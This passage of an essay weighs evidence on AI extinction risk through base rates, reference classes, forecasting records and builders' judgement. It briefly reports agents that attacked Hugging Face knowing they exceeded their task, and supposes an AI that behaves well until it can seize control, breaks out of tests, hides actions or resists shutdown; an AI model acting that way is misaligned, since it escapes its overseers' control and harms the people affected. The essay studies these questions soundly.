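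Mueller also jokes that people who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% can say they were 90% right if everyone is still alive in ten years. Survival would hardly test their forecast. Someone who now finds forecasts of 10% and 1% equally credible should move, after a decade of survival, only from 50% each to 48% for the first and 52% for the second. The only way to test such forecasters is to check, over many predictions, whether about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely happen.

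### What a hand-picked example shows

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, has complained that people keep telling him about one old fear that didn't come true, as though that meant fears about AI can't come true either. But people worried too little about tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin, both of which killed many people.

A simple calculation supports the complaint. Suppose you think it equally likely that 50% or 90% of past warnings were false. If somebody draws one warning at random and it is false, your confidence in the 90% figure should rise to only about 64%. But if somebody searches a hundred warnings for a false one, they are almost certain to find it under either figure, so finding it gives you no reason to favour one over the other.

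Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But it is a single case, and people have correctly called other things impossible, such as perpetual motion. He thought such stories might be meant to remind people of a longer list of mistaken dismissals, but then somebody would have to show that this list is longer than the list of correct ones, and hardly anyone tries.

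A single example can still refute a claim that something never happens. Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, once said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. Grady and Castro reply by citing newspapers that said bicycles drove people insane.

### A worked example

A historian who compiled the missing dataset might find 100 warnings comparable to the one about AI. Ten of them might be sound, meaning that the danger was real, whether or not people averted it. Without other evidence, the chance that the warning about AI is sound would then be 10%.

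The historian also recorded whether the technology's builders joined the warning. They joined 60% of the sound warnings, which is 6, and 15% of the 90 false ones, which is 13.5 on average. So 6 of the 19.5 warnings that builders joined were sound, or about 31%. In general the answer is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f),

where b is the base rate, s is the share of sound warnings that builders join and f is the share of false ones they join. The next table keeps s at 60% and changes the other two.

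| Base rate | Builders join 40% of false warnings | 15% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% | 57% |
| 30% | 39% | 63% | 84% |

These inputs are all made up, and the answers range from almost zero to near certainty. The formula can't settle the dispute, but it helps show where people disagree. Boran, for example, calls alarm from AI's own builders "a genuinely new development worth watching", which implies that builders seldom join false warnings. (It is not entirely new, since the scientists who called for a pause on recombinant DNA were developing it themselves.) Pitcher thinks that people in the industry bring up extinction whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention attracts investment. If he is right, f is high and their alarm is weak evidence of danger.

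More evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent of the builders' alarm. An independent sign that is also four times as common with sound warnings as with false ones would raise the chance that the warning is sound from 31% to 64%. But if a thousand professors sign a letter because they read what the builders said, the chance should stay close to 31%.

Even a low probability can justify precautions, as when householders insure against fires that are much less likely than 4%. The formula also treats all sound warnings alike, although a warning that AI will kill everyone calls for very different precautions from a warning that sawmills will ruin sawyers.

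### Which past cases are comparable

The example assumed that the historian knew which warnings to count, but nobody knows this for AI. A set of past cases chosen for comparison is called a reference class, and the philosopher Alan Hájek describes the difficulty of choosing one in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons has one risk of dying this year as a smoker and another as a runner. Philosophers had usually treated this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects the other main interpretations, including the one that defines probability as a person's degree of belief.

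An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because it has many customers. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. AI is a single case that fits at least four classes, and the record of past warnings looks different in each.

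| Class | Past cases | What followed | Why AI may not belong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer gadgets and media | Novels, bicycles, radio | The worst fears almost never came true | None of them acts by itself |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Hardship for some workers, no collapse | None could replace most intellectual work |
| Weapons | Poison gas, nuclear bombs | Mass deaths, but no final war | People decide when to use them |
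| A more capable species | Modern humans reaching new continents | Often very bad for the animals already there | People build and train AI |

Even within one class, the answer depends on which cases are included. Biologists used to say that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or 1% overall. But when Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer looked at fish, birds and mammals moved between Europe and North America, they found that about half established themselves and about half of those spread widely, or 25% overall. It is not obvious which rate is the better guide for AI.

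A class can also consist of forecasters. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, compares two groups of them and finds that those who made wild-sounding predictions about AI have been right for ten years, while the reasonable-sounding critics kept being wrong. He concludes that people should panic. The first group's good record on how fast AI would improve is some reason to listen to them about danger, though AI's progress and its danger are different subjects.

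### The argument over the outside view

Taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the present one, while the inside view reasons from those details. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before. When researchers asked when they usually finished such work, the students said 1 day before, so they would have predicted more accurately by taking the outside view.

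The economist Robin Hanson has long wanted to forecast AI using the outside view, which relies on how similar past cases turned out. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he suggested collecting all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before, then counting how often the event occurred, and how soon. This would directly test people who say that AI is different. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he chose which class of cases to count. He argued that an outside view works only when the class is obvious and experts have already recorded what happened the last dozen times. Hanson replied that the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand, is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

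In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side predicts from a different class of past cases. One blogger had classed belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared an intelligence explosion to past accelerations in growth. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and farmers every 860, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15, so the next phase might double every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would have compared an intelligence explosion to the origin of life and the start of human design, after which nothing went on as before. Whoever turned out to be right could say afterwards that their class had been the obvious one.

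Hanson's case shows that an outside view needn't be reassuring. His result is also sensitive to details. The last two accelerations were roughly 270-fold and 57-fold, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks and three months, both longer than Hanson's figure. He was much more conservative about when AI would arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the AI boom of the time looked to him like earlier ones. That timeline looks far too slow after the events of 2026.

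Yudkowsky compared the student essays to balls drawn from one barrel, where earlier draws tell you a lot about the next. He thought agriculture and self-improving AI came from different barrels, and that it was better to reason about causes, even if only weakly and vaguely. Hanson denied in the comments that he wanted to end the discussion. He saw the two views as a continuum and asked how well people had tested the concepts they relied on. He thought "intelligence" and "self-improving" had little record of use in forecasting. That was a fair criticism in 2010, but people have since begun to measure both.

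Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that the term "outside view" has become too vague to be useful. People use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction, among other things, and he guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The experimental evidence supports reference classes, but people use its prestige to justify the other methods too. He distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on a few loosely similar cases, such as treating AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species. A critical reviewer replied that people misuse many good words, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reviewer's own predictions. By Kokotajlo's standard, both the tech panic cycle and the comparison with a new species are analogies.

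One answer is to average over several classes. Suppose, for illustration, that the four classes in the table give chances of disaster of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and that you give them weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The average is 10.9%, and 5 of those percentage points come from the class you trust least. Reversing the weights gives 27.1%. The average therefore depends heavily on how much weight you give the comparison with a new species, and only an argument about what AI can do will help you choose that weight.

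The main limit of the base-rate argument seems to be that choosing which past cases to compare with AI requires some view of how AI might do harm, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary. Past cases are relevant if they share the features that could cause that harm, such as acting without direction or making mistakes that nobody can undo. Base rates are much more useful for narrower questions with many similar cases, such as how long hospitals take to adopt new equipment.

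### Why nobody remembers a correct extinction warning

Few of the fears in these lists were about extinction. Victorian doctors thought railway travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one killed a lineman in 1889.

There are far fewer technologies that somebody seriously thought might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, wondered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and his colleagues' calculations showed that it could not. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court, fearing it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already checked and found no danger. In 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler described "grey goo", tiny machines that eat the biosphere as they copy themselves, though he later regretted the phrase. Even with nuclear war and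 a few engineered diseases, there are only a handful of cases. Nobody has yet produced a similarly reassuring calculation for AI.

None of these warnings came true, but if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the warning was correct. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that this selection effect makes the historical record a biased guide to the largest risks.

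Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes this. People can't find an extinction in their own past, but their survival may still be informative. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. Half are safe, with a 1% chance of extinction per century, and half are dangerous, with a 50% chance. After a century, about 495 safe planets and 250 dangerous ones still have inhabitants. If you are equally likely to be on any of the surviving planets, the chance that yours is safe has risen from 50% to about 66%. That assumption is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence.

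Survivorship bias hides only disasters that leave no witnesses. The historical record would include any disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and it does include some near misses. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The frequency of smaller disasters can also help us estimate the frequency of larger ones. If disasters ten times as deadly were ten times as rare, there would be about 8,000 that killed at least a million people for each one that killed all 8 billion.

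AI has caused nothing like that, which is evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but only modest evidence, because a danger with a threshold may not cause smaller disasters first. A lump of uranium, for example, does not give off small explosions as it approaches critical mass. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would also cause few smaller disasters beforehand.

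*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the boldest conclusion from the record, arguing that the base rate for human extinction is zero and so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. Taken literally, this would make evidence useless, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting estimate, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A statistical rule of thumb is that an event that hasn't happened in n tries could still have a rate as high as about 3/n. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the risk of extinction from nature is probably below 0.1% per century. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, so the same rule allows a risk of extinction from them of up to 3.7% a year. AI agents that can run an attack by themselves have existed for perhaps a year or two, which is too short to put a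 useful limit on the risk from them.

### When "AI is different" cannot lose

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every comparison. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay, gives two examples. A sceptic says that rulers controlled enslaved populations for millennia, so people can control AI. The reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. The sceptic then says that no company is sacking its programmers to buy more chips, so AI is not improving itself. The reply is that a slightly better system will find a way round whatever is holding it back. Each reply may be right, but if people always imagine a system powerful enough to break the comparison, no comparison can count as evidence.

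The essay identifies three habits that protect the premise. People place superintelligence outside every sample of past cases. They assume that enough intelligence can remove any obstacle. They also describe the system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires. According to the essay, this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%.

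The essay also argues that if people can't agree on how to explain the past, they should do even worse at predicting something unprecedented by reasoning alone. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists disagree about how much the internet added to GDP. In an example the author takes from Dwarkesh Patel, Russian revolutionaries argued at length about objectivism and the working class, yet none foresaw the considerations that Patel thinks mattered most for economic development, such as voluntary exchange and knowledge scattered among many people.

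This is a good warning against long chains of reasoning. If an argument has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all five steps being right is 33%. But explaining an event can be harder than predicting it. By the mid-1950s doctors could predict that smokers would die younger, long before anyone understood how smoke causes cancer. Similarly, a weak chess player can be almost sure of losing to a computer without being able to predict the computer's moves.

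The accusation that no evidence could count against the premise also fits some of its defenders better than others. Patel changed his forecast because of what AI did in mathematics. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is uncertain, but it is evidence about self-improvement, and it could have been zero. The slavery comparison isn't wholly reassuring, since the enslaved people of Haiti overthrew their masters.

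A reply posted under the essay argues that its reasoning applies to both sides. The reply came from Luci, an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the question. If nobody can predict an unprecedented system, Luci argues, nobody can safely group it with enslaved populations or past panics either. Both sides should then be very uncertain, and uncertainty is a reason for caution when one possible outcome is far worse than the others.

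The first part of this is right, but the second needs more support than uncertainty, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider. The downsides of caution also matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic precautions would do harm. A human reader replied more modestly that history is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all intellectual work. AI has a much clearer way of doing that than electricity or the telephone had. This reader also saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning about whether people will lose control of AI, and recommended humility about the results.

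### Making the premise testable

The claim that AI is different becomes testable when its proponents name the difference, its expected effect, and a date. Anyone who thinks AI research has passed the threshold for runaway growth should expect progress to keep accelerating after the numbers of chips and staff stop growing. Anyone who thinks more capable agents are harder to control should expect the rate of unauthorised actions to rise from one model to the next under the same safeguards. Anyone who thinks AI will replace most intellectual work should be able to give a date by which displaced workers will stop finding other jobs.

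We can use the 31% from the earlier worked example to show how much such a test could tell us. If a certain result has a 70% chance of appearing when the warning is sound and a 20% chance when it is false, seeing it raises the chance that the warning is sound from 31% to 61%. Not seeing it by the agreed date lowers the chance to 14%. If the result is equally likely whether the warning is sound or false, the chance stays at 31% whether or not the result appears.

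Sceptics also need to say what would count against their view. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI within the decade after 2025 would disprove their view or make it outdated. A columnist who expects the panic to look silly in 30 years has also made a prediction, but it will take that long to check. Nobody can safely test the final step of the warning, that AI would take control if it could, so people will have to judge it partly from how the earlier steps turn out.

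## How far to trust the people who build AI

Nobody can yet test how a much more capable system would behave if it could take control, so many people rely on the judgement of builders, the researchers and engineers who develop AI. Builders often hold beliefs they can't fully argue for. Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, gives a first-person example in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He spent years as a journalist watching technology fads such as big data come and go. In 2012 a machine-learning system easily beat its rivals at recognising images, mainly because it used more data and computing power than anyone had before, and progress sped up from there. Someone who has watched this approach succeed for over a decade may be sure it will keep working without being able to say exactly why.

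This is an engineer's intuition, a judgement drawn from close experience that its holder cannot fully put into words. Some such intuitions are excellent. Experienced nurses on wards for premature babies can often tell that a baby has an infection before a blood test confirms it, and many can't at first explain how. Others are nearly worthless, such as most fund managers' feelings about which shares will rise. Both groups have years of experience, so experience alone can't account for the difference.

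### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explained the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent a career studying how experts go wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions saved lives, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed. They borrowed their account of intuition from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who thought it was simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned.

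If that is right, an intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens next, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The nurses meet both conditions, while a pundit who forecasts world politics twenty years ahead meets neither. The pundit may feel just as sure, so Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

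They also point out that one person can meet the conditions in one part of a job and fail them in another. This seems to be true of AI's builders.

| What a builder might judge | How regular it is | Feedback the builder gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the next model can do in tests | Fairly regular | Clear, within months |
| How models misbehave in the laboratory | Partly regular | Often quick, but only on what people notice |
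| How fast hospitals will change their work | Weakly regular | Slow, and mostly reaches other people |
| Whether a superintelligence would take control | Unknown | None |

AI builders have formulas that predict some aspects of a model's performance. OpenAI accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. No comparable formula exists for a new model's effects on employment. Those effects take years to appear, many other things also affect employment, and economists usually do the measuring.

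### Rutherford, Simon and Hinton

Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, knew more about atomic nuclei than almost anyone. Physicists in his laboratory fired particles at atoms, but so few hit a nucleus that the energy released was always less than the energy needed to fire them all. Rutherford was right about that method, but Szilard thought of another, the chain reaction, in which the reactions themselves would supply the particles. Rutherford's experience helped him judge the method he knew, but it didn't make him a good judge of what somebody else might try.

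The novelist H. G. Wells had done better. Malik (2024) recalls in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* that a 1914 novel by Wells described atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. But Wells, an outsider, took the physics from a popular book by Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford. Wells was more willing than most insiders to imagine what people might do with that knowledge.

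Simon made the opposite mistake. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, so he had experience of machines that reasoned, but only on small problems. In larger problems, the number of possibilities grew far faster than computing power. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also lists their 1958 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which actually took 39 years.

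In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average income had risen by 48% since 2015. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

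Hinton predicted that AI would become very good at reading scans and that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. He had decades of feedback on image recognition, and AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, though more slowly than he expected. But the number of radiologists hospitals need also depends on how many scans doctors order, who is liable for a mistake and what else radiologists do, and Hinton had no practice at predicting any of these.

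Three famous cases and a short list of recent ones can't show how often builders are right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success and four failures so far, but it collects only the most prominent predictions. Some of the failures were near misses. Amodei had forecast that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Anthropic itself was not far short of that by the following May.

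### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected better evidence in 2022 through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it describes as the largest of its kind (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the tournament, 80 experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

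By 2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts. The table gives some of the results.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened in July 2025 |
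| Average chance given to the actual results on four AI questions | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million | 0.01 million |

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, although they too expected it to be slower than it was. On clean energy, the experts were less accurate. In both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which brought them closer to the truth about AI and further from it about hydrogen. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, and AI happened to advance quickly. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

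Most individuals also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that simple formulas usually outperform human judgement where the regularities are weak. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still did no better than the trend rule.

The institute then checked whether forecasters' accuracy was correlated with their views about extinction, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens the case for using short-range accuracy to decide whom to believe about AI's dangers, but it doesn't settle the question. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so someone could have predicted AI's progress perfectly and still lost points on other subjects, such as hydrogen.

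Discussion did not bring people much closer either. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. Answering one of the best questions they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap. Most of the disagreement is therefore about things nobody expects to observe this decade.

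### What panels and surveys of experts expect

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, was meant to map the whole range of views. Most of its experts do not build AI. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks.

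LEAP's experts expect much slower progress than company leaders, who Wladawsky-Berger notes predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. AGI was defined as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, without costing more than five times as much.

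In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Between summer 2025 and this survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and their median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters were slower than the experts to begin with, but they seem to have learned more from their mistakes.

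The average LEAP expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress had come closest to the truth. The figure is widely repeated, and many readers, Wladawsky-Berger among them, took it to mean that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrects that reading. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose a slower scenario.

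Surveys of AI researchers come closer to measuring what builders think. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. A check for response bias found that most groups replied at similar rates. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5%.

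But the researchers also put a 50% chance on machines being able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. If a change of wording can move the answer by decades, the researchers probably don't have a settled intuition to report. The analysis adds more uncertainty because each researcher gave only three points on a curve, and analysts have to fill in the rest and then combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* If three people's best guesses are 2030, 2050 and 2150, for example, the middle one is 2050 and the average is 2077.

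### Almost everyone expected too little

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some of his own, with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

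Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

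The 2054 estimate casts doubt on the view that people who build AI can judge its capabilities but nothing else. Most people who publish at AI conferences have never trained a leading model, so their feedback may be hardly better than an outsider's. The company leaders had an advantage over most AI researchers because their staff see the newest models months before anyone else.

Todd's results are also less independent of each other than they appear. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell between the two outcomes. The faster pace did last, so everyone who had doubted it made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, programming and revenue. That is closer to one mistake than to ten, and if progress had slowed again, the company leaders would have been badly wrong on every question.

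Nearly all of this evidence concerns what AI can do and how much revenue it brings in. Todd does record that most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But hardly anyone has scored forecasts of harm, partly because the harms most important to this debate either have not happened or would leave no one alive to score them.

### Commercial interest

Even an expert with good feedback may have a reason to mislead. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the whole debate. He was dismayed that journalists treated Coxon's warning as authoritative because Coxon had helped to build the technology. He says the companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everybody else, and that the danger is part of the myth,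 since only something extraordinary could be so dangerous. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the same people then present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe.

This argument clearly has some merit. Investors pay more for a company whose product might change the world, and discussing extinction in ten years can draw attention away from surveillance or working conditions today. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, alleges a different motive: some company heads want regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and would gain from fewer rules, so the same suspicion applies to him.

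A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it is only weak evidence that the claim is false. Ball's history also shows that the industry did not invent the fear of superintelligence, though it may have spread it. He notes that Coxon's claims were not new, and that Bostrom had made similar ones in a 2014 book. OpenAI did not exist then, and ChatGPT was eight years away. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make what seems a sensible argument that the leaders' calls for a slowdown may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

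### Self-selection and shared assumptions

People can be honest and still be unrepresentative. Suppose one in ten qualified engineers expects AI to transform the world soon, and these engineers are nine times as likely as the others to join an AI company. Half of the company's engineers will then hold this view before they have learned anything there. Their agreement mostly reflects who applied, though it looks like a conclusion drawn from the evidence.

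In 2023 many prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the world to take the warning seriously, since the alarm was loudest among the developers. Fisher and Severini object that this made a divided field look united, and that those who expect AGI to transform society share assumptions about how technology and history work that no laboratory experiment supports. Some builders say much the same. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

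Changes of mind are better evidence than agreement because they are harder to explain by selection. Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years when he announced in 2023 that he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. Seeing what the new language models could do had changed his mind. A company could help outsiders judge its staff's views by asking new employees for their forecasts in their first week and again two years later.

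### Warnings that cost something

People rarely give up a job or risk their wealth to raise the value of a former employer. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the fastest-growing companies in the world. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

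What these three people gave up is good evidence of their sincerity, so it largely answers the charge of commercial interest, at least for them. Self-selection is still a problem, because the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, while those who see little danger stay in their jobs and don't make the news.

Other builders with as much experience disagree. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI might destroy humanity, and LeCun thinks this is nonsense. Jerry Kaplan, another veteran, still thought the pessimists were mistaken after the summer's incidents with rogue agents (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). If long experience of building AI gave people a reliable sense of its dangers, the most experienced builders should agree more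 than they do. At least some very accomplished builders have unreliable intuitions about the danger, and we can't tell which ones from their experience.

### Bregman's argument

Bregman proposes choosing between them by their records. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a critic who called generative AI a dead end in 2024, and found only one correct. By contrast, Kokotajlo forecast in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. He was then at a small nonprofit, with "nothing to sell". Bregman concludes that we should also believe people like Kokotajlo about the catastrophe.

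Matthews had made a milder version of this argument in April in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calling it a blunt heuristic. His examples included Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate. He also cited a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Actual investment was heading for $650–700 billion.

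Few of these people were building AI when they made their forecasts. Mostly they assumed that existing trends would continue and worked out what that implied. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says he reasoned in 2021 that once models could predict text well, the obvious next step was to train them to produce it, which would give chatbots. The step after that was to have them produce much more text while working towards a better answer. Anyone could follow and check this reasoning, so the record is better evidence for extrapolating trends than for trusting AI developers' intuition.

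Bregman's choice of examples also makes the contest too easy. Zitron is a weak representative of the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the economic effects to be slow, and so far they have been. Among the optimists, Elon Musk wrongly forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bregman says that the world is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At that rate the world would have been roughly four months behind. Progress has sped up since, and Bregman's figure seems to give more weight to AI's part in AI research, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much such figures depend on what people count.

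The main difficulty is inferring danger from capabilities. The chance of a takeover is the chance that somebody builds a system capable of one, multiplied by the chance that such a system would do it. A good record on capabilities is evidence about the first number. If you had put the first at 20% and the second at 5%, your risk estimate would be 1%. If Kokotajlo's record then persuaded you to raise the first to 60%, your estimate would rise to 3%. That is a large change, and Bregman is right that many people haven't made it. But you still wouldn't share Kokotajlo's view, because your second number would still be 5%.

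In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) grants that people with alarming views have the better record of predicting what AI can do, but he doubts that superintelligence will arrive as fast or change as much as they expect. He adds that no argument for this doubt is conclusive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that the alarming views may be right, and public decisions should reflect that.

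There is some evidence on the second number too, though not from benchmarks. For years researchers such as Russell and Yudkowsky predicted that capable systems would pursue a goal in ways their makers had not intended, while many experienced people found the idea silly. Rodney Brooks (2017), one of the most successful roboticists of his generation, called it "just plain dumb" to imagine a program clever enough to subvert society for its goal yet unaware that it was causing people problems. He was right that a capable system would understand such things, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task and did so anyway.

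This counts in favour of those who made the prediction, and it is more relevant to danger than any number of correct forecasts about mathematics. It is still a long way from a takeover. The institute or a similar body could test Bregman's argument properly by asking builders, superforecasters and sceptics how often, over the next year, agents will break out of tests, hide what they have done or resist being shut down, and then seeing who was right. Builders get prompt feedback on those questions, so if their intuition about danger is any good, their answers should be the first evidence of it.

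## Assessments from outside the laboratories, and how to combine them with the builders' view

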